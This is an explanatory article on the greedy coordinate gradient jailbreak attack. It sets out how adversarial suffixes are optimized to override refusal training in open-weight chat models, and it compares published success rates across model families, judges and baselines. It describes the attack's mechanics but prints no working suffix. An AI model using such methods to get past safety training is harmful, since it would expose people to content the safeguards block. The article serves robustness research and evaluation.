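# Why greedy coordinate gradient attacks succeed more often on some open-weight model families than on others

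## How the attack works and which models are compared

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an automated method for getting a chat model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. It searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker places after a harmful request. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and ran it on two freely downloadable models. It succeeded on nearly every request to Vicuna and on clearly fewer requests to Llama-2-chat. Later tests found gaps between other model families too. Researchers still use GCG, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports runs on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

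### Open weights and refusal training

A chat model begins as a pretrained model, or base model, which is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The weights are the billions of numbers that this training adjusts. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download.

Pretraining alone does not teach a model to reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers add that behaviour afterwards, usually in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses, some of which can be refusals. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes one such example, in which the prompt asks for a brutal roast with swearing and the annotator's example response apologizes, declines and suggests something kinder. Preference optimization then trains the model to favour higher-rated responses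 over lower-rated ones. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model.

Some researchers go a step further with adversarial training, which generates attacks against the model during training and teaches the model to refuse them.

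All of these methods work by shifting probabilities. After a harmful request, a well-trained chat model assigns most of its probability to openings such as an apology, and a very small but nonzero probability to openings such as "Sure, here is". Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture that any training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it will leave the model open to adversarial prompts, and they consider their results consistent with it.

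Access to the weights, which security researchers call white-box access, makes the search for such prompts much easier. Someone who uses a model through a company's website sees only the text it returns, while someone who has the weights can also compute the gradient, which describes how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output. *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defending models against malicious instructions hidden in their input data, uses GCG as a worst-case test because the attack needs gradients, which many real attackers don't have.

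In a worst-case test like this one, a suffix that works proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed search doesn't prove that it has none, because a different search or a larger attack budget (the computation allowed) might still find one.

### What the search tries to lower

Before a chat model receives the user's message, software places it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the system, user and assistant turns begin and end. The system turn can hold a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user does not write. For Vicuna, the documentation of FastChat, the code repository behind the model, includes a short system prompt that describes a conversation in which the assistant "gives helpful, detailed, and polite answers to the user's questions". In the setting that Zou and colleagues consider, the attacker controls only the user's turn, so the suffix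 sits after the request and before the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a chosen target phrase. The search measures progress by the target loss:

L = −log p(target phrase | prompt and suffix)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole phrase, and the prompt includes the request, the chat template and any system prompt. The model generates one token at a time, so p is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given everything before it. The loss is then a sum with one term per token. It is zero if the model is certain to produce the phrase and grows as the phrase becomes less likely.

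The difficulty tends to lie in the token at which refusing and complying diverge, as an invented example shows. Suppose the target phrase has ten tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.1 (using natural logarithms). If the first token has a probability of only 0.001, because the model is about to apologize, and the other nine stay at 0.9, the loss rises to about 7.9, nearly all of it from that first token.

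The target phrase is an affirmative opening that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a description of what the user asked for. Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not targeting a complete harmful answer. Many different answers would count as compliance, and some may be far more likely under the model than the one the attacker wrote. A full answer also fits only one request, whereas an attacker may want a suffix that works on many. Targeting the opening can be enough because a model tends to continue the way it began, which Zou and colleagues describe as putting the model into a "mode" in which the harmful content follows.

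The target reply also restates the request, because a search aimed only at the word "Sure" could find a suffix that cancels the request and asks for something harmless, such as a joke. The model would then agree without producing the harmful content.

Even the longer target phrase is only a proxy for real compliance. In the 2026 runs on Qwen2.5, a suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests got the two models to answer, but about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, and the harmfulness scores stayed close to zero. A model may also comply in words that do not match the target phrase.

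### One step of the search

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens in their experiments, and the Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. That makes roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, far too many to search blindly. Even replacing a single token allows 640,000 different changes, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. GCG narrows the candidates with an estimate that takes little compute, then checks the remaining ones exactly.

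GCG uses the gradient to estimate how replacing a token would change the target loss. Each input token is represented as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a one in that token's entry and zeros everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list has one number for each token in the vocabulary, which approximates the change in loss from putting that token in the position. A single backward pass computes these numbers for every position in the suffix. For each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative values, since these are expected to reduce the loss most.

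The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a larger change. GCG therefore randomly samples candidate suffixes from the shortlists, each differing from the current suffix by one token. The original experiments used a few hundred candidates per step. GCG runs the model on every candidate and computes the exact target loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step computes a new gradient for it.

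The algorithm, as Zou and colleagues wrote it, compares the candidate suffixes only with each other, not with the suffix they came from. The loss can therefore rise on a step where every candidate is worse than the current suffix, even though it falls over the run as a whole.

Most of these techniques are older than GCG. HotFlip, from 2017, also ranked token swaps by gradient, but it took the top-ranked swap without checking the actual loss. AutoPrompt, from 2020, added that check but tried replacements at only one preselected position per step. GCG considers candidates from all positions in the same step. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor but found that it made a large difference for the same number of model runs per step, especially on Llama-2-chat.

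The procedure so far produces an individual suffix, optimized for one request. GCG can also produce a universal suffix, a single string optimized over many requests. To do this, it sums the gradients and losses across the requests, adding each new request only after the current suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues optimized on 25 requests and tested the result on 100 others not used in the search. They also tested suffixes optimized on one set of models against different models. This is called a transfer attack, and it doesn't require access to the target model's weights.

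An individual suffix has to overcome one refusal, while a universal suffix has to exploit something that many refusals have in common, so a success rate for one variant does not measure how well the other works.

### How researchers count successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which the attacked model gives a response judged harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standardized comparison of attacks and models, define it for a given harmful behaviour y as

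ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attack inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's response to one of them, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a simple rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. In HarmBench a response counts if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result contains mistakes. This keeps a model's competence separate from its willingness.

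Published attack success rates (ASRs) depend partly on how the attack is evaluated. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the phrase-matching judges used in earlier work, changing how long a response the model could generate could change the ASR by up to 30%.

The ASR also doesn't account for harmful requests the model would have complied with anyway. Some models comply with a fair number of direct requests, which have no suffix. Subtracting the success rate on direct requests from the ASR gives the gain over baseline, which is closer to the suffix's own contribution.

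### The model families

**Vicuna** comes from LMSYS, a research group with members from UC Berkeley and several other universities. LMSYS announced the first version in March 2023 (*Vicuna*, 2023). It had fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. LMSYS warned at the time that it had not optimized the model enough to guarantee safety.

**Llama-2-chat** is a chat model that Meta released in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta built it from the pretrained Llama 2 models with supervised fine-tuning followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

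**Mistral 7B Instruct** is a model that the French company Mistral AI fine-tuned from its own base model, Mistral 7B. Mistral AI's release announcement, *Mistral 7B* (September 2023), describes the Instruct model as a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanism. That description covers version 0.1, and some later comparisons use version 0.2.

Meta released **Llama-3 Instruct** in April 2024 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each built on the Llama 3 base model of the same size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Llama 3.1 as a separate release from July 2024, so results for one version do not necessarily hold for the other.

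**Gemma** is a family of small open-weight models from Google DeepMind, first released in February 2024. The original models have 2 and 7 billion parameters (*Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, 2025). The chat versions start from Google's own pretrained Gemma models.

According to FastChat's version table, Vicuna releases up to v1.3 are based on Llama 1, while v1.5, released on 1 August 2023, is based on Llama 2. Zou and colleagues first posted their paper in July 2023, so their Vicuna was probably based on Llama 1. If so, their comparison with Llama-2-chat involves two different pretrained models as well as two different kinds of fine-tuning.

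Vicuna v1.5 allows a cleaner comparison because it starts from the same pretrained weights as Llama-2-chat. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* describes its training as supervised fine-tuning on around 125,000 shared conversations. If GCG succeeds more often on Vicuna v1.5 than on a Llama-2-chat model of the same size under the same test conditions, pretraining cannot be the reason.

Model size also seems unlikely to explain the gap. Mazeika and colleagues compared six families, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that success rates hardly changed with size within a family but differed greatly between families. They conclude that training data and procedures matter far more than size. The evidence against size is fairly direct, but the case for training is weaker because families differ in many respects at once. Their system prompts, chat templates and refusal wording differ,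 some have much larger vocabularies, and some comply more readily before any attack begins. Attack budgets also vary between papers. It is unclear which of these differences produce the gap in GCG's success.

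## Published success rates, model by model

### The original comparison

Zou and colleagues published the first figures for the gap, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. They optimized a separate suffix for each of the first 100 requests in AdvBench, their set of about 500 harmful requests. The suffixes succeeded on 99% of these requests for Vicuna and 56% for Llama-2-chat. Both models ran with their default conversation templates. A universal suffix succeeded on 98% of new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2-chat.

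The gap is therefore 43 percentage points with individual suffixes but only 14 with a universal one. The universal suffix's higher success rate on Llama-2-chat is surprising, because optimizing a suffix for a single request should be easier. Later measurements found that individual suffixes succeeded more often than universal ones.

A response counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, which Zou and colleagues note may take human judgment to decide. Mazeika and colleagues, in their survey of earlier evaluations, list the method as phrase matching. In either case, the judge probably did not create the gap. AdvBench also contains a set of harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model output word for word. GCG managed this for 88% of the strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2-chat, and checking for an exact match leaves no room for a lenient judge.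 (In this test the search controlled the whole user message, so these are not suffix results.)

The gap also appears with AutoPrompt, a method older than GCG. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of the individual requests to Vicuna and 45% of those to Llama-2-chat.

### HarmBench's design and results

Two models are too few to say much about families. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences under the same conditions. They compiled the acceptable use policies of four AI developers, then wrote 510 harmful requests that most people would not want a public chatbot to fulfil. They tried to exclude requests that someone might make for a legitimate reason.

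Of the 510 requests, 110 involve images. The other 400 are text only and come in three types:

- 200 standard requests, which are short and self-contained, much like those in AdvBench.
- 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage of background information, such as a profile of the person whom the attacker wants to deceive.
- 100 copyright requests, which ask the model to reproduce protected books or song lyrics.

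This is a more varied set than AdvBench, in which Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after merging near-duplicates.

HarmBench also standardized the conditions that earlier papers had left open. Every model generated up to 512 tokens and always chose the most probable next token, so chance played no part in the response. A version of Llama 2 13B, trained for the benchmark to recognize successful attacks, judged the responses to standard and contextual requests. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set, compared with 70% for the phrase matching used with AdvBench. The test for copyright requests was stricter because the response had to contain the protected text.

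Success rates vary widely with the type of request. On standard requests, individual GCG suffixes succeeded 90.0% of the time on Vicuna 7B, 88.0% on Mistral 7B Instruct and 34.5% on Llama-2-7B-chat. On contextual requests the figures were 80.0%, 95.0% and 58.0%. On copyright requests they were 2.0%, 8.0% and 3.0%.

HarmBench's headline figures average all three types of request, which gives 65.5% for Vicuna, 69.8% for Mistral and 32.5% for Llama-2-chat. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the total and almost never succeed on any model, so even a model that complied with every other request would score only about 75%. Most of the difference between Vicuna's 65.5% and the 99% from 2023 comes from these copyright requests, rather than from a weaker attack or a stronger model. The standard requests are the closest match to AdvBench and the better basis for comparison with other papers.

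HarmBench tests Vicuna v1.5, which was fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights as Llama-2-chat. Individually optimized suffixes succeeded on 90.0% of standard requests for Vicuna and 34.5% for Llama-2-chat at 7 billion parameters, and on 87.0% and 28.0% at 13 billion. The gap must therefore come from changes to the weights after pretraining or from how each model was prompted.

### Differences between families

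In HarmBench, GCG with individual suffixes succeeded on 28.0% to 36.0% of standard requests against the three Llama-2-chat models. It succeeded on 75.0% to 90.5% against thirteen other open-weight models, from families that include Vicuna, Mistral, Koala, Baichuan 2 and the first generation of Qwen. The only model on which it succeeded less often than on Llama-2-chat was one that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG.

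The two Orca 2 models, which Microsoft fine-tuned from Llama 2, fall between these groups. Individual suffixes that GCG optimized on the model under attack succeeded on 56.0% of standard requests to the 7-billion-parameter version and 58.0% to the 13-billion version. The 56.0% figure overstates the smaller model's robustness, because the direct search evidently missed suffixes that work. Mazeika and colleagues also optimized suffixes jointly on two Llama-2-chat models and two Vicuna models, then tried them on every model in the benchmark. These suffixes succeeded on 82.4% of standard requests to Orca 2 7B.

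Results for the jointly optimized suffixes suggest that Llama-2-chat's low figures have a different explanation. These suffixes succeeded on 83.7% of standard requests to Vicuna 7B and 84.3% to Mistral 7B Instruct, but on only 16.8% to Llama-2-7B-chat, even though Llama-2-7B-chat was one of the four models used in the search and Mistral was not. The gap therefore remains when the models receive the same suffixes. This test is not entirely neutral, because a joint search may make most of its progress on the models that are easiest to attack, but it does show that Llama-2-chat resists strings that work on several other families.

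### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran standard GCG on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 random AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Success rates were again very high on Mistral (94%) and Vicuna (91%), but lower on Qwen2.5 (45%), Llama-2-chat (40%) and an early DeepSeek chat model (11%).

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They ran the attack ten times on each request with different random seeds and averaged the results. As judged by GPT-4o, it succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for the Qwen model, 39.9% for the Llama model and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

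Put side by side, the four studies give the following success rates. The HarmBench figures are those for standard requests.

| Model | Source | Requests | Judge | Individual suffix (%) | Universal suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Zou and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | Reasonable attempt | 99 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 90.0 | 85.2 |
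| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Eddoubi and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 91 | – |
| Vicuna-13B v1.5 | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 87.0 | 80.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 88.0 | 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Eddoubi and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 94 | – |
| Qwen 7B Chat | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 79.5 | 73.3 |
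| Qwen 14B Chat | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tan and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 62.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Eddoubi and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 45 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Zou and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | Reasonable attempt | 56 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 34.5 | 20.0 |
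| Llama-2-7B-chat | Eddoubi and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 40 | – |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 28.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Trained classifier | 36.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tan and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 39.9 | – |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | Eddoubi and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | GPT-4 | 11 | – |
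| GPT-OSS-20B | Tan and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 4.0 | – |

### How much the figures for one model vary

With individual suffixes, success rates range from 90% to 99% across studies for Vicuna-7B and from 34.5% to 56% for Llama-2-7B-chat. Results for Llama-2-7B-chat differ much more with universal suffixes, where the original paper reports 84% and HarmBench reports 20.0%. Vicuna's rates probably vary less partly because almost any search succeeds against it, so changing the details of the search makes little difference. For a model that is harder to attack, the result depends on how thoroughly the attacker searched.

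Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) report an even lower figure for Llama-2-7B-chat in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a study of how much the choice of judge matters. They ran GCG with all 520 AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then gave all 1,040 responses to each of eight automated judges. The first author also labelled every response by hand. By these labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2-7B-chat and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

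The automated judges gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7%, a wide range in relative terms but far below the 34.5% to 56% in other papers. One of the eight judges, HarmBench's classifier, gave Llama-2-chat a rate of 4.4%. Mazeika and colleagues had obtained 34.5% for the same model with a HarmBench classifier and similar requests. A difference that large must come mainly from the attack and the prompt around the request. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which success rates varied with the attack budget, the model's configuration and the prompt template.

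The judges could also recognize harmful output. Wan and colleagues tested the same two models with an attack that disables refusal by altering the model's internal activity, and every judge scored it at least 58 percentage points above GCG.

The choice of judge matters more when models have similar attack success rates. The hand labels show no meaningful difference between Llama-2-chat and Llama-3, and six of the eight judges put their rates within one percentage point of each other. But HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2-chat and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Which model a paper reported as more robust could therefore depend on which of these two judges it used.

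Wan and colleagues traced both results to particular kinds of response. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the author had labelled as successes, most of them answers to requests for fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the author had not counted as successes. Phrase matching classed 32 of these as refusals, and most were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checks the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. One person assigned the hand labels, so they are only one reasonable standard, but a refusal is clearly not a successful attack.

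Tan and colleagues found that the choice of judge had a much larger effect. On AdvBench, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% under phrase matching and 62.6% under GPT-4o. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. With phrase matching, the Qwen model looks about as easy to attack as Vicuna. They could not use phrase matching for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's written reasoning rarely contains phrases such as "I'm sorry", even when it doesn't comply.

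Phrase matching added about 30 points here but very little in the study by Wan and colleagues. It miscounts mainly responses that neither refuse nor help, such as an answer to a different question. Wan and colleagues had few of these because nearly every response was a plain refusal.

Response length can also change phrase-matched rates by up to 30%. Because papers used different lengths, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that comparisons across them had been "effectively meaningless". That conclusion is fair for differences of 10 or 20 points but seems too strong for the gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. The gap appears within each study that tested both models, and each of those studies used the same judge and response length for both.

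### Does success fall as models get larger?

Tan and colleagues concluded from their three models that GCG succeeds less often on larger models in general. They suggested that this is because the target loss of a larger model has a more complicated shape, with more places where the search can get stuck. The success rates do fall as model size increases, from 62.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 39.9% at 1 billion and 4.0% at 20 billion.

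However, the three models come from three developers, so they differ in training data, safety training and chat template as well as size. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before answering, unlike the other two. With only one model per family, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

The pattern also weakens on harmful coding requests. When Tan and colleagues ran the same attack on a set of these, GPT-4o judged 66.1% of attacks on the Qwen model successful and 63.4% of those on the Llama model. Separate runs varied by about 4 points, so the two rates are practically level, even though one model is twice the size of the other. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B remained far lower, at 12.3%.

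Comparing sizes within one family is a better test, and HarmBench includes six families with more than one size. HarmBench bases its conclusion about size on a chart that pools four attack methods, but its detailed results list GCG separately. When GCG optimizes a separate suffix for each standard request, its success rates on Llama-2-chat are 34.5% at 7 billion parameters, 28.0% at 13 billion and 36.0% at 70 billion. In each of the other five families, the rates for the smaller and larger models differ by 0.5 to 6.5 points, and the larger model has the higher rate in four of the five. With 200 requests per model, differences of this size could easily be chance.

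The result for Llama-2-70B-chat is particularly hard to explain by size. The model has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, yet GCG succeeded on 36.0% of standard requests to it. The comparison by Eddoubi and colleagues is also evidence against the size explanation, because its five models are all about the same size but the success rates range from 11% to 94%.

The case against a size effect is weaker for suffixes that have to work on many requests or models. Universal suffixes succeeded on 20.0% of standard requests to Llama-2-7B-chat, 8.7% to the 13B version and 5.5% to the 70B version. The rate also fell with size for Orca 2, from 46.3% to 28.8%, but rose for Baichuan 2. Suffixes optimized jointly on Llama-2-chat and Vicuna did worse on the largest model than on the smallest in five of the six families, though the difference for Llama-2-chat was under two percentage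 points. These results are harder to interpret because a single lucky or unlucky run affects the whole figure for a universal suffix, and a transferred suffix may fail simply because the target is unlike the models it was optimized on.

HarmBench also includes no models smaller than 7 billion parameters. Models of around 1 billion parameters may be easier to attack than larger models in the same family. The success rates for Qwen2.5 are consistent with this, at 62.6% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 45% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but they come from different studies with different judges. Testing several sizes of one recent family under the same conditions would give stronger evidence.

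Model size does affect GCG's success on HarmBench's copyright requests, for a reason unrelated to refusal. The success rate on Llama-2-chat rises from 3.0% to 6.0% to 10.0% as the model grows, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that smaller models are unable to reproduce the protected text. This is another reason to leave copyright requests out when comparing models of different sizes.

### Which rankings hold up

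The best-supported finding is that the attack succeeds much more often on Vicuna than on Llama-2-chat. Three studies tested both models at 7 billion parameters with individual suffixes and found gaps of 43, 55.5 and 51 percentage points, despite using different requests and judges. The two studies that tested Mistral 7B Instruct found that its success rate exceeded Llama-2-chat's by a similar margin. The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction, particularly for universal suffixes, where the difference between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat is 14 points in one paper and 65 in another.

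Neither Vicuna nor Mistral has a consistently higher success rate. Vicuna is two points higher on HarmBench's standard requests, while Mistral is 15 points higher on the contextual ones and three points higher in the 2026 comparison. There is also no good evidence that Llama-3 differs from Llama-2-chat. Both had very low rates under Wan and colleagues' conditions, but those conditions also produced by far the lowest figure for Llama-2-chat, so Llama-3's 5.0% is not comparable with Vicuna's 90% from another paper. Llama-3.2-1B is a separate and much smaller model, so its 39.9% is weak evidence of Llama-3-8B's rate.

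A family's position can change between generations, as Qwen's did. In HarmBench, the first Qwen chat models had attack success rates of 79.5% and 83.5%, close to Vicuna's. In the comparison by Eddoubi and colleagues, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 45%, within the margin of error of Llama-2-chat's 40% and about half of Vicuna's 91%. The stability that Mazeika and colleagues found within families applies to different sizes of the same release, which usually share a training recipe, and not to later releases under the same name.

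The very low figures for DeepSeek 7B Chat and GPT-OSS-20B each come from one study. Both call for caution because GCG can do poorly on a model that other suffixes break easily, as happened with Orca 2. Tan and colleagues also used a relatively small search to save computation, so the 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B is a weak guide to what a longer attack would achieve. None of the five studies tested a Gemma model, so these comparisons don't show where Gemma ranks.

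## How often each model complies without any attack

A model with little safety training can have a high GCG success rate because it already complies with most harmful requests without an attack. Zephyr 7B, a chat model that its developers built on Mistral 7B without training it to avoid harmful answers, has the highest GCG success rate on HarmBench's standard requests, at 90.5%. But it also complies with 83.0% of the same requests without a suffix, so GCG adds only 7.5 percentage points. SOLAR 10.7B, which also had no specific safety training, has a GCG success rate of 75.0% and complies with 74.0% of direct requests.

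### Gain over baseline and converted share

The gain over baseline corrects for compliance without an attack by subtracting the direct-request rate from the attack success rate (ASR). *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports this difference instead of the plain ASR.

The gain has a ceiling, however, and the ceiling differs between models. If a model already answers 86 of 100 direct requests, no suffix can add more than 14 points. A model that refuses all 100 leaves room for a gain of 100. To compare such models, it helps to ask what share of the refused requests the attack converts into successes:

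converted share = (ASR − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

The figures on the right are percentages. The numerator is the gain, and the denominator is the percentage of requests that the model doesn't comply with when asked directly.

### Direct-request rates

Llama-2-chat almost never complies with a direct harmful request. In HarmBench, the 7B and 70B models complied with none of the 200 standard requests, and the 13B model complied with one. Vicuna 7B complied with 21.5%, Vicuna 13B with 13.5%, and Mistral 7B Instruct with 46.0%.

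Other sets of requests give a similar contrast between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024) reports 15.8% for Vicuna-13B and 0% for Llama-2-13B-chat. Meade and colleagues used five sets and found that Vicuna-7B responded harmfully to 12% of requests on average, and Llama-2-7B-chat to none. Vicuna's rate ranged from 2.5% to 35% across the sets, so a baseline measured on one set can't simply be subtracted from an ASR measured on another.

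A high baseline can also mean that the requests are not very harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier comparison of attacks. In that comparison, Llama-2-7B-chat had complied with 31% of direct requests and Vicuna-7B with 52%. Some of the 160 requests were ordinary questions, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that only one of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities clearly did so.

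This problem probably doesn't account for Mistral's 46% in HarmBench. Llama-2-7B-chat answered nearly a third of the 160 requests but none of HarmBench's standard ones, which suggests that few of the standard requests look innocent.

### The calculation on two types of request

HarmBench suits this calculation because Mazeika and colleagues ran direct requests under the same conditions as GCG. The table gives their success rates for individual suffixes and direct requests, and the gains and converted shares calculated from those rates.

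| Model | Type of request | GCG (%) | Direct request (%) | Gain (points) | Converted share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Contextual | 95.0 | 86.0 | 9.0 | 64 |
| Vicuna 7B | Contextual | 80.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 58 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Contextual | 58.0 | 3.0 | 55.0 | 57 |
| Vicuna 13B | Contextual | 88.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 79 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Contextual | 58.0 | 9.0 | 49.0 | 54 |
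| Mistral 7B Instruct | Standard | 88.0 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 78 |
| Vicuna 7B | Standard | 90.0 | 21.5 | 68.5 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Standard | 34.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 35 |
| Vicuna 13B | Standard | 87.0 | 13.5 | 73.5 | 85 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Standard | 28.0 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 28 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | Standard | 79.5 | 7.0 | 72.5 | 78 |

The first three rows cover requests that come with a passage of background information. Mistral has the highest ASR of the three models and Llama-2-chat the lowest, but the gain is 9 points for Mistral, 28 for Vicuna and 55 for Llama-2-chat. The converted shares are nearly equal, at 64%, 58% and 57% respectively. On these figures alone, GCG would seem to work about as well on a Llama-2-chat refusal as on a Mistral or Vicuna refusal, and Llama-2-chat would seem to have the lowest ASR only because it refuses more often.

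The data don't support that conclusion. Mistral refused only 14 of the 100 contextual requests, so its converted share of 64% is only nine requests, and two more successes would have raised it to 79%. The 13-billion-parameter models also differ clearly on the same requests, with converted shares of 79% for Vicuna and 54% for Llama-2-chat.

On standard requests, the rates are no longer nearly equal. The attack got Mistral to comply with 84 of the 108 requests it had refused (78%), Vicuna 7B with 137 of 157 (87%), and Llama-2-7B-chat with 69 of 200 (35%). These samples are also larger, and differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

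The converted share also has a weakness, because it covers a different set of requests for each model. Llama-2-7B-chat refused 97 contextual requests, including many that Mistral answered. If the 14 that Mistral refused were the most blatantly harmful, they may also have been the hardest to convert, and Mistral's share would then understate how easily GCG overcomes its refusals in general. A fairer test would use only requests that all the models refuse, which requires results for each request, not just totals.

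Like the ASR, the share depends on how good the search was. For Orca 2 7B on standard requests, the share is 25% with individual suffixes, which is lower than for Llama-2-7B-chat, but 70% with jointly optimized suffixes.

### When a suffix spoils an answer

The formula assumes that a suffix never turns a compliant answer into a refusal or any other kind of failure. HarmBench has clear counterexamples. On contextual requests, adding a GCG suffix lowered the success rate from 87% to 80% for Starling 7B, from 85% to 73% for SOLAR, and by three or four points for the two Orca 2 models. It fell from 48% to 21% for R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG.

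R2D2's result makes sense because its training taught it to refuse prompts with this kind of suffix. The cause is less clear for the other models, though a nonsense suffix may distract them from the request. Meade and colleagues set negative gains to zero, which simplifies their results but hides cases where the suffix lowers compliance.

If r is the percentage of requests that a model answers directly but not with the suffix, the true converted share is

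(ASR − baseline + r) / (100 − baseline)

The original formula sets r to zero, which gives the lowest possible value. For Llama-2-7B-chat on standard requests, that value is exact because the model complied with none of them without an attack. The shares for Mistral and Vicuna are at least 78% and 87%. If the attack spoiled any of their compliant answers, the true shares are higher and the difference from Llama-2 on standard requests is larger.

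The assumption matters much more for contextual requests. The share of refusals that the suffix converted must be between 57% and 60% for Llama-2-7B-chat, but the totals allow anything from 58% to 100% for Vicuna 7B and from 64% to 100% for Mistral. If the suffix spoiled five of Mistral's 86 compliant answers, it must have converted all 14 refusals.

### The same calculation with stricter judges

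Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested 50 AdvBench requests both directly and with GCG. Under phrase matching, one of their three scoring methods, GCG raised the success rate from 0% to 34% for Llama-2-7B-chat, from 30% to 90% for Vicuna-7B, and from 8% to 74% for the more recent Qwen3-8B. The converted shares are 34%, 86% and 72%, respectively. The Llama-2 and Vicuna shares are almost the same as on HarmBench's standard requests.

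Their strictest criteria required an answer to be specific, convincing and not a refusal, as judged by another Qwen3 model. By these criteria, the rate rose from 0% to 18% for Llama-2-chat but only from 24% to 34% for Vicuna. The converted shares are therefore 18% and 13%, and with so few requests the difference means little. Perhaps the suffix often stops Vicuna from refusing without getting a useful answer out of it. If so, the two families differ partly in how often they refuse, and differ less in how much harmful help they give.

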